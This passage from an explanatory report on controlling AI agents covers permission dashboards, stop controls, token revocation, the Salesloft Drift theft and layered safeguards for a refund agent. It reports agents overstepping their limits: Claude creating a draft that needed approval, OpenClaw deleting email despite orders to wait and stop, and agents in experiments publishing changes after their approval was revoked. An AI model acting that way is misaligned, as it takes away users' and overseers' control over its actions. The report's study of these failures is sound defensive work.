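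The derivation step determines how closely the policy follows the user's choice. Nine of the systems can use what the user specified unchanged. Four have a model translate the user's instructions, seven have a model predict the policy, and a few offer more than one method. As with ConLeash's labels, reliable enforcement doesn't help if the model's translation is wrong.

Twelve of the 21 systems enforce policies through ordinary code or a direct decision by the user, methods that Michael and Roesner prefer to classifier review. They found no system that combined either method with a formally defined policy language and little work for the user. None of the proposals included a proof that its enforcement program was correct.

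Users also need to be able to change or withdraw a permission after granting it. Only six of the 21 systems clearly allow this, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Most of the researchers seem to have concentrated on getting the first decision right, but users often know less about the agent at that point than they will a week later.

### What a user should be able to see

A user can correct a permission only if they know it exists. A useful page would let the developer with the coding assistant answer the questions in this table. The entries in the middle column are invented, and the last column shows what is available in the dashboard Sharma and Grossman built for AC4A.

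| What to show | Example for the coding assistant | AC4A's dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Connected accounts | GitHub, connected on 3 October | The applications and the resources in each |
| Resources and operations | Read issues in acme/booking-app | Every active permission, by resource and action |
| Standing rules | Allow reading, ask before commenting, never delete | Active permissions, which all allow something |
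| Expiry | Access ends on 10 October | No end dates |
| Sub-agents | A web searcher with no GitHub access | One set of permissions for both of its agents |
| Actions, and under whose name | Coding assistant read issue 31 for the developer | A log of each access and the permission that allowed or blocked it |

AC4A lets a user create a permission by picking a resource and an action, or by typing a sentence, such as a request to let the agent see July's calendar. A model translates the sentence into a permission, which the user can inspect and edit before it takes effect. Other systems hide this translation step. The dashboard can also turn the list of active permissions back into plain sentences.

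When AC4A blocks an access, it shows which part of the required permission is missing. The user can also watch the browser agent's view, with the blocked parts covered, next to the full web page. So someone who has granted access to June appointments can check whether the agent can see one in July.

How much the user controls depends on what the agent is set to do when a request is blocked. It can ask for the missing permission, look for another approach that stays within its limits, or have a model draft a permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, called "YOLO", the model both drafts and grants the permission without the user's approval. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond keeping a log.

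Even a complete list of grants can mislead users about what an agent can access. Suppose a user lets the agent read the calendar for October 2026 and later for the whole year. AC4A keeps both permissions. If the user then revokes the October permission, the agent can still read October because the full-year permission covers it. Sharma and Grossman leave users to manage such overlaps. A clearer display would show what the agent can still access after each change and, in this case, warn the user that the agent can still read October.

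AC4A is a research prototype, and its case studies didn't test whether people understand the dashboard. If several people shared an agent, the log would also need to record which person the agent was working for.

### What current products show

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, using accounts they created for the purpose. The products may have changed since, and the researchers could only infer what happened inside the agents.

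Claude's chatbot offered fairly detailed settings, letting users choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for individual operations in a connected Gmail account, such as creating a draft. But with drafts set to "Needs approval", Claude created one without asking. The request appeared in the browser's technical log as not requiring approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

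An unsent draft does little harm, but the settings page was wrong on a simple point, and few users would ever open the log that showed the error. The researchers found no way to turn this behaviour off except by blocking the tool.

In Claude Cowork, old grants were hard to find and remove. A new session didn't inherit an earlier session's permission to read or delete files in a folder, but the earlier session stayed in the app's history and still had that permission if the user reopened it. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently withdraw this access only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. A list of current folder permissions, with a button to remove each one, would have dealt with both problems.

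OpenAI's products varied just as much. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and users couldn't approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It freely used the browser to do things that required permission in chat mode, including opening Gmail. Codex had a visible switch for automatic review, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session, so users couldn't have the model review file edits while making decisions about email themselves.

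None of these designs would give the developer everything in the table, but the fixes needn't be elaborate. Claude's settings already listed operations separately, and Codex told users when a model might approve actions for them. A product that did both would let users choose which operations to hand over and see who approved each one.

### Full Disk Access on the Mac

A list of connected accounts also leaves out anything the agent can find on its own. PocketOS's agent found its Railway token by itself, and no settings page would have listed that connection. An agent that can read a whole computer may find many such tokens, along with everything the computer's owner has written or received.

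On a Mac, users grant this access through a setting called Full Disk Access. Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026) explains that the setting bypasses most of the system's privacy controls so that backup apps can work. A backup app normally just copies files, but an agent with the same access can read the user's messages and decide what to do next. According to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, desktop agents such as OpenClaw, Dots and Meta's Muse often encourage people to turn the setting on.

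In early October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten the process. In a statement quoted by Engadget, it said some developers are exposing users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without the users' full knowledge, which can also compromise the privacy of the people they communicate with. Those people have no settings to control someone else's agent. Apple said that in future, users who want to grant the access "can only do so with very explicit user action". It didn't name a developer, describe the new controls or give a date.

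As described, Apple's planned change would alter how users consent without reducing the access they grant. ETV Bharat's *Apple Plans Stricter Mac Privacy Controls Amid Growing AI Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added an optional feature in August that lets ChatGPT's Mac app read, summarise and send text messages. The feature requires Full Disk Access. A clearer warning would help users understand that this also exposes their files and browsing history, but they would still have to accept all of it or give up the feature. A separate permission for messages would match the access more closely to what the task needs.

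A dispute over Muse shows why users need a record of the permissions they have granted as well as a warning. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, wrote that Muse's Mac app had read his messages even though he thought he had refused permission. Meta replied that he must have opted in. A dated record of who turned the permission on and when the app first used it could have settled much of the argument.

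Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* reports, based on Apple's release notes, that macOS 27 no longer asks the user when an app tries to open data belonging to another developer's app. The system denies the request by default without showing a prompt, so an agent can't wear the user down by asking repeatedly. Users who want to allow access have to go to the Privacy & Security settings.

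The drawback is that a blocked app may not report that it was blocked. Crosley notes that the system still gives the app a normal-looking location for the data, and when the app later fails to read it, the error looks like a missing file. An agent might then tell its user that the file doesn't exist, or search for a copy elsewhere.

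## Does a withdrawn permission stop the agent in time?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, tried to stop an agent that was clearing out her email but couldn't do it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant she ran on a Mac mini and controlled through chat messages. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that she had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

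This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context window, so OpenClaw compressed the earlier conversation to make room, a step called compaction. Yue says the instruction to wait disappeared in the process.

The agent then moved hundreds of messages to the bin or the archive. In the screenshots that Willison (2026) posted, one command is labelled "Nuclear option" and covers everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, told it "do not do that", and ordered it to stop in two ways, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The agent carried on until she reached the computer and killed its processes.

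Like Lemkin's code freeze at Replit, Yue's instruction to wait and her orders to stop were only text in the model's context. OpenClaw did have a stop command that worked outside the model, but it responded only to particular words. A reader told Yue that sending only "stop" would have ended the current task, and that she would have had to repeat it if several were queued. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* notes that she never sent the word by itself.

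OpenClaw 2026.2.24 added more stop phrases, including "please stop", "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my email" would presumably go to the model like any other text.

The story is based on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that none of it was real. But OpenClaw's developers added the exact words she used, which suggests they took the problem seriously.

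### Five things a stop button might do

A button marked "stop" or "revoke" can do at least five different things. The table applies them to an agent that is deleting email.

| What the button does | Effect on the deletions | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the session | The agent stops working | The mail service completes requests it has already received |
| Cancels queued actions | Deletions waiting to run are dropped | The agent proposes more |
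| Invalidates the credential | The mail service refuses the agent's requests, once it knows | The agent uses another credential |
| Removes a standing rule | The agent has to ask before it deletes | Another rule allows the same deletion |
| Undoes effects | Deleted messages return to the inbox | The agent deletes them again |

Killing the processes ended Yue's session but didn't disconnect the mailbox, so OpenClaw could presumably have opened it again as soon as she restarted the program.

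Ending a session doesn't always cancel the task, either. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, version 2026.9.2 resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This is useful after a crash, but any program that does this has to record whether a task crashed or the user stopped it. Otherwise, the deletions could resume when the computer restarts.

Cancelling queued actions is harder when an agent starts several at once. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls in agent frameworks and found that cancellations and timeouts could leave work running. While one action waited for approval, another started alongside it could go ahead. Khan describes this problem as mostly latent, because current leading models usually carry out consequential actions one at a time.

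Removing a standing rule affects only future decisions, and a second rule may still allow the same access, as AC4A's overlapping calendar permissions showed. Whether the agent's past actions can be undone depends on the service. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in its bin for 30 days, so a user can restore them within that time, but the agent could also have sent messages that nobody can take back.

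An interface could offer these as separate buttons, such as "stop this task and cancel what's queued" and "disconnect Gmail". Someone watching an agent empty their inbox needs the first button immediately. They can press the second a minute later, and how soon it takes effect depends on the token.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

When a user disconnects an agent from a service, the authorisation server that issued the agent's tokens should invalidate them. Under RFC 7009, an OAuth standard from 2013, an application requests this by sending the token to the server, which confirms that it issued the token to that application and then invalidates it.

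The effect of a revocation request depends on which token the application sends. An access token lets the agent use the service, and a refresh token lets it get new access tokens. If the application revokes the refresh token, RFC 7009 says the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it can revoke access tokens. If the application revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token active, and the agent can use it to get another access token and continue.

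Cancelling a token at the authorisation server doesn't by itself block any requests, because the agent presents the token to a different service. Some tokens are random strings that the service has to look up, so it finds out if they have been cancelled. A self-contained token includes the user, the scope and the expiry time, along with the authorisation server's digital signature. A service can verify the signature without contacting anyone, which is fast and works even when the authorisation server is down, but a revoked token still passes this check because its signature hasn't changed.

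Suppose a self-contained token lasts 60 minutes and the user revokes it after five. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it for another 55 minutes. At one call a second, the agent can make 55 × 60 = 3,300 more calls.

RFC 7662, from 2015, lets the service ask. It sends the token to the authorisation server, which replies that the token is active or inactive and can add details such as its scope. Asking on every call adds a network request each time and stops the service from working whenever the authorisation server is unavailable. Many services therefore reuse an answer for a short time. If r is the time left on the token and c is how long the service reuses an answer, a revoked token can work for at most

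min(r, c).

A service that never asks has no limit c, so the delay is simply r.

| Arrangement | Longest delay after revocation | Calls at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token revoked at minute 5, service never asks | 55 minutes | 3,300 |
| 5-minute token, service never asks | 5 minutes | 300 |
| 60-minute token, service reuses each answer for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 |
| Service asks on every call | Only calls already past the check | Usually 0 or 1 |

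The second row is a short lease. The authorisation server stops renewing the token, and the agent's access ends within five minutes even if the service never receives notice of the revocation. A lease also ends if everybody forgets about it, so it is better than revocation at removing access that an agent no longer needs. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends temporary credentials for every agent.

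Tokens with shorter lifetimes must be renewed more often. If the authorisation server goes down for ten minutes, an agent with five-minute tokens will stop partway through its work. Shorter lifetimes also don't help if the agent holds a refresh token that nobody has revoked.

Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, one system can notify others when it ends a session or withdraws a credential, so they don't have to keep checking. A mail service that receives such a message can refuse the agent's next call, even if the agent's token has 55 minutes left. But the service has to subscribe to the messages and act on them, and a message can arrive late or not at all, so a short expiry time is a sensible backup.

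All of these delays begin when somebody revokes the token, but PocketOS lost its database before Crane had any reason to revoke the one the agent had found.

### Salesloft Drift: revoking every token at once

In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens for 12 days before anyone cancelled them. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI sales assistant made by Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to other services through OAuth, most commonly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records.

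McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* says intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. They didn't need to trick the assistant or learn any customer's password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Google's security researchers, describes how the thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* says Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

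On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Revoking both kinds of token mattered because a thief with a refresh token could have used it to get a new access token after the old one was cancelled.

The first revocation covered only the Salesforce connection, because Salesloft believed that customers without that connection were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves also had tokens for Drift Email, a separate feature, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection between Drift and Workspace. It then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as possibly stolen.

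Revoking Drift's tokens couldn't recover the exported data or disable the other credentials in it. Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves had searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Employees sometimes paste such credentials into support cases, so each customer had to search its own records for them and replace any it found. Larsen and colleagues also recommended shorter session timeouts in Salesforce to limit how long a stolen session lasts.

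The thieves used Drift's access directly, so no agent ignored its user in this case. But the same steps would apply to an agent, and an agent with a broad token can collect other credentials just as quickly. The 55 minutes were also short compared with the 12 days. Faster token checks would have made little difference before 20 August, because the tokens were still valid until then.

### When approval ends between the check and the action

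A service can check an agent's token on every call and still carry out an action that someone has just cancelled. Suppose an agent has permission to deploy software, and a manager approves one deployment. The agent reads the approval, but the manager withdraws it while the agent is preparing its request. The token is still valid because the manager cancelled only the deployment, not the agent's account. The software hasn't changed, so a check for changes to it will also pass.

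The stale-consent problem that EffectGuard addresses arises when the effect changes after someone approves it. Here, the approval disappears and the effect stays the same. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization to cover both. At the moment of commit, the service must confirm five things together:

- a live grant: someone entitled to approve this effect has done so and hasn't withdrawn the approval
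- current facts: anything the approval relied on, such as the version of a document, is still the same
- finished dependencies: any work that had to come first, such as another agent's review, is complete
- the exact effect: the target, operation and contents of the request match what the person approved
- a valid path: nobody has cancelled or replaced the part of the workflow that is making the request

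The service has to make these checks and apply the change as one indivisible operation, for example inside a database transaction. Otherwise, someone can withdraw the approval after the checks but before the change.

"Together" also means that all five must come from the same approval. Santos-Grueiro explains why with the example of a support ticket. A person gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. A person gives approval 4 for version 8 and then revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

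| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still live? | Yes | No |
| Is it for the current version, 8? | No | Yes |

A carelessly written program might check separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8. Approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, so the program updates the ticket. But approval 3 is for a version that no longer exists, and the only person who approved a change to version 8 has since withdrawn that approval.

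If J stands for an approval and s for a check, the careless program tests

∀s ∃J: J passes s,

which means that for every check, some approval passes it. The correct test is

∃J ∀s: J passes s,

which means that some single approval passes every check. Santos-Grueiro enforces this by labelling each piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to. If approval 4 were still live, it would pass every check and the update could go ahead, whatever had happened to approval 3.

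Removing the label check from the test software caused it to apply an update based on two partial approvals. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in cases built to produce it, so there is no sign yet that it has caused trouble in a released product.

Things get more complicated when one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the tickets, since a single transaction can't usually cover both. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation, which permits one exact change, works once and soon expires. The ticket service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. But the reservation still works if somebody revokes the approval after the approval service has issued it. If the reservation lasts τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the change can happen up to

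τ + 2ε

after the reservation was issued. For a reservation of one second and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, that is 1.02 seconds.

Shorter reservations narrow this gap, but more of them expire before anyone can use them. In cloud tests with 16 processes changing separate records, every one-second reservation succeeded, compared with about 96% of those lasting a tenth of a second.

### Seventeen advisories and twelve revoked deployments

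Santos-Grueiro looked for this kind of failure in released products and found 17 security advisories describing flaws that the makers had since fixed. Thirteen concerned OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code.

In 12 of the 17, nothing changed between approval and action, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the prompt hadn't shown. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. One OpenClaw flaw let a script run after someone had rewritten it, and another let a queued action run after the owner had tightened the policy.

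Only the queued action closely resembles a withdrawn permission, so the advisories are better evidence that products match approvals to actions badly than that they ignore revocation. They can't show how often either problem happens, and OpenClaw may have so many advisories partly because people have examined it closely.

A separate experiment tested revocation directly. Agents running on OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production. After the agent had read the approval to publish, the release system revoked it without notifying the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each performed the task four times under each arrangement.

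When the release system checked only that the code and its destination hadn't changed, all 12 changes whose approval had been revoked reached production. Commit-time authorization blocked all 12 and still let through the 12 changes whose approval was live. After the refusals, the agents published to a staging site in 11 cases, using a separate approval mentioned in their instructions, and stopped in one.

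The design guarantees the 12-to-none result, because a system that never checks the approval can't detect that it has been withdrawn. The experiment is more useful for showing that the check fits into a real publishing process without blocking valid work. It also shows that testing the code doesn't reveal the problem, since every unauthorised change passed its tests.

Santos-Grueiro also measured what agents do when someone tells them about a change. Each model had 36 runs in which the approval ended, or something it depended on changed, while the agent was working. Agents were instructed to make the approved change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed its task without authority. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of Fable's requests, so its figures are out of the remaining runs.

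| Model | No notice | Notice sent | Agent could check the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Telling the agent that its permission had been withdrawn worked well for the three strongest models and is worth doing. Giving the agent a way to check its permission helped much less, because most models rarely used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the withdrawal in 34 of its 36 runs, but Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12. A notice can also come too late. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had sent its final request along with the preparatory steps, before any notice could reach it.

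A typical authorisation check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer with CommitGate, the software that makes the checks, than with a simpler program making the same checks. The whole process, including getting and using a reservation, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Few users would notice this when a model takes seconds to choose an action.

Unnecessary refusals are likely to bother people more. In one set of tests, each approval applied to a particular version of the whole ticket, so editing any field cancelled it, even a field the agent had never read. Agents also caused refusals themselves. All five models sent two updates at once under approvals for version 7, and the service refused the second because the first had created version 8. A rule tied only to the relevant fields would avoid some of these refusals, but whoever writes it has to know in advance which fields matter.

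The larger obstacle is that the service itself has to support these checks. A company can add them to its own release system, but not to somebody else's mail service. The checks also give no protection on any route that bypasses them.

### What revocation can't reach

Commit-time authorization can refuse an action that hasn't happened. It can't retrieve information that the agent has already seen.

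Suppose a company assistant reads a salary file at 10:00 and an administrator revokes its access at 10:01. At 10:02, an employee asks what a colleague earns. The assistant can answer from its context window without opening the file, so the file service never receives a request it could refuse. This is why Parkinson and colleagues' limits on combinations last until someone discards the session's context.

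Discarding the context may not be enough if the agent has saved what it read. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote a new rule in a file called MEMORY.md, where it would survive compaction. An agent can also store a customer's address or a password in such a file, and a new session may load it. For their limits, Parkinson and colleagues assume that the session's memory and caches disappear with its context.

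Revoking an agent's access can't take back a message that the recipient already has. The sender can post a correction or ask the recipient to delete the message, but has to rely on their cooperation. Some services can delay an action that would otherwise be final, as Railway now does for 48 hours when a program deletes a volume. Revoking the agent's access during that delay can prevent the deletion if it also cancels the pending request.

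Copies that the agent has passed on are the hardest to trace. A sub-agent may have its own token, obtained by exchanging the main agent's. The token exchange standard leaves it to each implementation whether revoking the original token also cancels the new one. If an administrator revokes only the main agent's token, the sub-agent may keep working. Data can also spread further than any credential, as it did in the Drift theft. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't follow information once it reaches an unrelated person or program.

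Administrators therefore need to know what an agent read and whom it contacted before deciding that revoking its access has dealt with the problem.

### Containing an agent after an incident

Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to cut off a misbehaving agent in several ways at the same moment. Help Net Security describes four parts to their plan:

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Revoke credentials and suspend sessions | Stops the agent from working and from logging in again |
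| Block outgoing connections | Keeps data from leaving while old tokens still work |
| Disable tools and freeze the agent's state | Stops queued calls and preserves evidence |
| Restrict data and increase logging | Protects what the agent hasn't reached and records further attempts |

When one part of a revocation is slow or incomplete, another can still stop the agent. If a service keeps accepting a revoked token for 55 minutes, a block on outgoing connections can stop the agent from reaching that service in the meantime. If the agent has a second token that nobody knew about, disabling its tools may still prevent it from using that token. If tokens are stolen, the company's network controls don't help because the thief connects from outside the network, so the company has to rely on the service that issued the tokens.

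Freezing the agent's state conflicts slightly with the need to clear what it has read, because investigators want the full context but the company doesn't want an agent to resume work with it. Keeping a locked copy for the investigators and starting any later work in a fresh session would satisfy both.

Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. For example, a mail agent might have a limit of 20 deletions a minute unless its owner has approved more. Such a limit would have saved most of Yue's messages without her having to find the right word or run to her computer. It would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent there needed only one request.

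Deciding what counts as unusual takes time. The advice is to collect at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning the detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents keep running during that time. A fixed limit on deletions or payments can work from the first day, although it will sometimes stop legitimate work.

The SANS Institute's page for the related event labels the AWS session as sponsored by AWS. Following the advice to combine several kinds of containment doesn't require buying AWS's products, but AWS does sell tools for the automatic detection it argues for. AWS also says that some behaviour calls for immediate containment and some for human judgement.

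Automatic containment can itself cause damage. A document on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it. For example, an agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave some duplicated and others missing. The document also says that companies often improvise during an incident and can cause more harm than the attacker.

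It recommends deciding beforehand what each AI component does for the business, how to contain it, what the business would lose under each option and who may accept that loss. The decision is easy for an agent that drafts customer replies, since people can write them for a day. An agent that processes refunds might instead finish the current refund and refuse new ones. Someone with authority over refunds should make that choice before an incident, when there is time to ask the engineers what would break.

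Investigators then have to reconstruct what happened. Rittenhouse and Johnson want every prompt, tool call and response kept in storage that nobody can alter. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, called for a similar end-to-end record after Yue's case, so that companies can't simply blame the algorithm (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The Drift thieves deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, and customers could use them to look for stolen data.

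A complete log also contains everything the agent read, including any passwords. Companies therefore have to restrict access to the log as carefully as access to the original data, and decide how long to keep the log.

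## Putting the layers together and testing them

Revocation helps only after someone notices a problem, so an agent also needs limits that work before then. An agent that issues refunds for an online shop is a convenient example of how to combine the controls, because its mistakes can be measured in money. The shop and its numbers are invented.

A customer writes that a $32 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and requests a $32 refund. It runs unattended, day and night, under its own identity. The shop wants it to issue small refunds by itself.

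### The order of checks

The agent's token lets it read orders attached to open support tickets and request refunds for those orders. The agent can't list the shop's customers or change prices. The payment company's key, which allows far more, stays on the shop's tool server, where the agent can't read it. The refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. A planted request to send a refund to a different account fails because the tool has no field for an account.

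Fixed rules come next. UT Austin's slides separate three questions: whether a request is complete, whether the things it refers to exist, and whether this agent may request this effect. A request can pass the first two tests and still break the shop's policy. The rules also check that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, and that the refund is no more than the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds. A running total caps refunds made without human approval at $500 a day. The tool server refuses any call the rules don't cover. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this default refusal the most critical pattern in agent security, according to Help Net Security.

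A classifier then compares the request with the shop's written refund policy. It might detect that the customer complained about a late delivery but the agent recorded a breakage. To do this, it needs the customer's message, which could contain planted text. The shop can accept that risk because the classifier can't override a rule and can only stop a refund or send it to a person.

Refunds of $50 or more, and smaller ones the classifier flags as doubtful, go to a member of staff. The prompt shows the order, the amount paid, earlier refunds and the customer's photo of the damage. If nobody answers, the refund waits. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a format for checks on agents' actions, similarly requires that when a policy sends an action to a person, the host must pass it to an approval system, or refuse it if none is available.

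Just before paying, the tool server checks again that any approval is still valid, the amount is unchanged, nobody else has refunded the order and the refund fits within the daily limit. Other refunds may have gone out while a person was reviewing the request. The shop can't include the payment company's system in its own database transaction, so the tool server adds the refund to the daily total first, sends the request, and subtracts the refund if the payment company refuses it. Each refund also carries a unique reference number so that the payment company can recognise a repeat. Without it, an agent that lost its connection and tried again could pay the customer twice.

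The tool server then writes a receipt. In UT Austin's slides, the receipt includes the approval, the conditions the server rechecked, the other system's own reference, and both the predicted and observed effects. Microsoft would add the agent's identity, role and scope, and a number that links the tool call to events in other systems. Microsoft warns that a log containing only the model's replies is useless to investigators.

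Finally, the token expires after 15 minutes. The authorisation server issues a new one only if tickets are waiting and nobody has suspended the agent.

In this order, faster checks come before slower ones. Rules take milliseconds, a classifier may take seconds, and a person takes longer, so staff shouldn't have to read a request that a rule would refuse.

### Ten refunds or 900

Suppose a software update wrongly marks hundreds of $49 orders as lost in delivery, and the agent refunds one per second. Refunds below $50 don't need confirmation, so no prompt appears. There is no attacker, and the agent is following the shop's policy.

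The daily cap limits the loss to 10 × $49 = $490, because an eleventh refund would bring the total to $539. Without the cap, one 15-minute token permits 900 refunds, or $44,100. Revoking the token after two minutes reduces that loss to 120 × $49 = $5,880, if the revocation takes effect immediately.

More generally, let a be the size of each refund, n the number of refunds per second, C the cap and t the number of seconds until the token stops working. The loss is

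min(a × ⌊C/a⌋, a × n × t),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number.

| Arrangement | Refunds stop after | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500 cap | 10 seconds | $490 |
| No cap, token revoked after 2 minutes | 2 minutes | $5,880 |
| The same, but the tool server reuses each token check for 30 seconds | Up to 2.5 minutes | Up to $7,350 |
| No cap, token expires | 15 minutes | $44,100 |
| No cap, token renewed all day | 24 hours | $4,233,600 |

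The last row is a theoretical limit, since the shop would run out of orders or money first. But renewal is a real weakness of this design. Tickets would still be waiting after 15 minutes, so the authorisation server would issue another token unless someone had suspended the agent. A stricter server would also refuse to renew the token of an agent that had issued far more refunds than usual.

Lowering the confirmation threshold to $40 would trigger prompts for these orders, but not if the next fault affected $39 orders. It would also trigger one prompt a second, too many for anyone to answer carefully. The cap works without anyone having to guess the size of the next mistaken refund.

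When the agent reaches the cap, the tool server should suspend it and send one alert, instead of sending staff a prompt for each of the other 890 requests. The suspension should last until a person lifts it, because a cap that resets at midnight would allow another $490 every day.

The tool server also has to keep the total accurate. If two requests arrive together when the total is $441, a careless check could approve both and bring the total to $539, so the server must check and update the total in one indivisible operation. Losing the total is worse. Microsoft explains that each check under its specification is independent, so the host has to supply any information about earlier calls that the policy requires. If the host restarts and reports a total of zero, the policy engine applies the rule correctly but to the wrong total, and allows another $490.

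### When several layers fail together

The mistaken "lost in delivery" label gets past most of the layers. The token is valid, the rules allow refunds for lost orders, and the classifier finds the request consistent with the shop's policy. If the orders cost more than $50, staff would see the same label in the prompt and probably click "allow". The final check would find that the label hadn't changed, and the receipt would record it as the reason for the refund.

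The cap still works because it counts money and doesn't use the label. Checking the delivery company's own tracking record would also help, unless the faulty update used the same data.

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of bad refunds. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of bad refunds get past all three. But if half of each check's misses come from a wrong label they all use, at least 5% get past, about 50 times as many. Adding a fourth check that uses the same label would barely lower that share. A person and a model can also miss the same things, as Anthropic found in an experiment with testers.

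Shared accounts have a similar effect. If one administrator account can edit the rules, approve refunds, renew tokens and delete log entries, anyone who steals it can raise the cap, approve a large refund and remove the evidence. The shop should divide these powers between accounts so that the person who edits the rules can't also approve refunds, and it should keep the log under a separate login. If the payment company offers a daily limit, the shop can set a second cap there that its own administrator account can't change.

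The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, gives two examples of shared failure. In one, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on its old permission to use sensitive account functions. Because the company running the agents hasn't separated them properly, the attacker then reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds.

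In the other, an agent that installs software updates can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent has the access it needs, so it does both. Its broad write access lets it cause the damage and also delete part of the record of it. The six agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them.

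### What each layer adds and costs

| Layer | What can happen without it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | A planted instruction gives access to other customers' orders | Someone has to change the role when the job changes |
| Fixed rules and cap | Hundreds of small refunds go out unnoticed | Upkeep, and refused refunds on busy days |
| Classifier | Refunds satisfy every rule but don't fit the complaint | Seconds per request, and some wrong refusals |
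| Confirmation | Large refunds go out on weak evidence | Staff time, and customers who wait overnight |
| Final check | The shop pays twice, or pays after someone withdraws approval | A short delay, and refusals when an order changes |
| Record | The shop can't tell which refunds to investigate | Storage, and restricted access to customer data |
| Expiry | A forgotten or stolen token keeps working | Renewals, and stoppages if the authorisation server fails |

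How much these drawbacks matter depends on the size of the shop. Suppose it issues 12 refunds a day and a careful decision takes 33 seconds, the median for the fullest prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. A person could approve every refund, as UT Austin's scheme would require, in under seven minutes a day. This would also expose the faulty refunds early, because a twelfth request in 12 seconds would look odd even to someone who believed the label. With 2,000 refunds a day, reviewing each one as carefully would take more than 18 hours, so a large shop has to let most of them through without asking anyone.

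The cap will sometimes block legitimate work. If 30 customers receive a faulty batch of $25 lamps, their refunds come to $750, and the last ten have to wait for a person to approve them. The shop can choose a better cap by looking at several months of refunds, including its busiest days. Refunds that a person has approved shouldn't count towards the cap, or one approved refund of $450 would leave almost no room for small ones.

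If this shop had to drop one layer, the classifier would probably be the best one to drop. The refund tool has only two arguments, and fixed rules can check both, so a second model would add little. A classifier is more useful for a coding agent, which can write the same command in too many ways for fixed rules to cover easily. The shop would be unwise to drop the cap, because it is the only layer that stops the faulty refunds before anyone notices them.

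### From an inventory to a rehearsal

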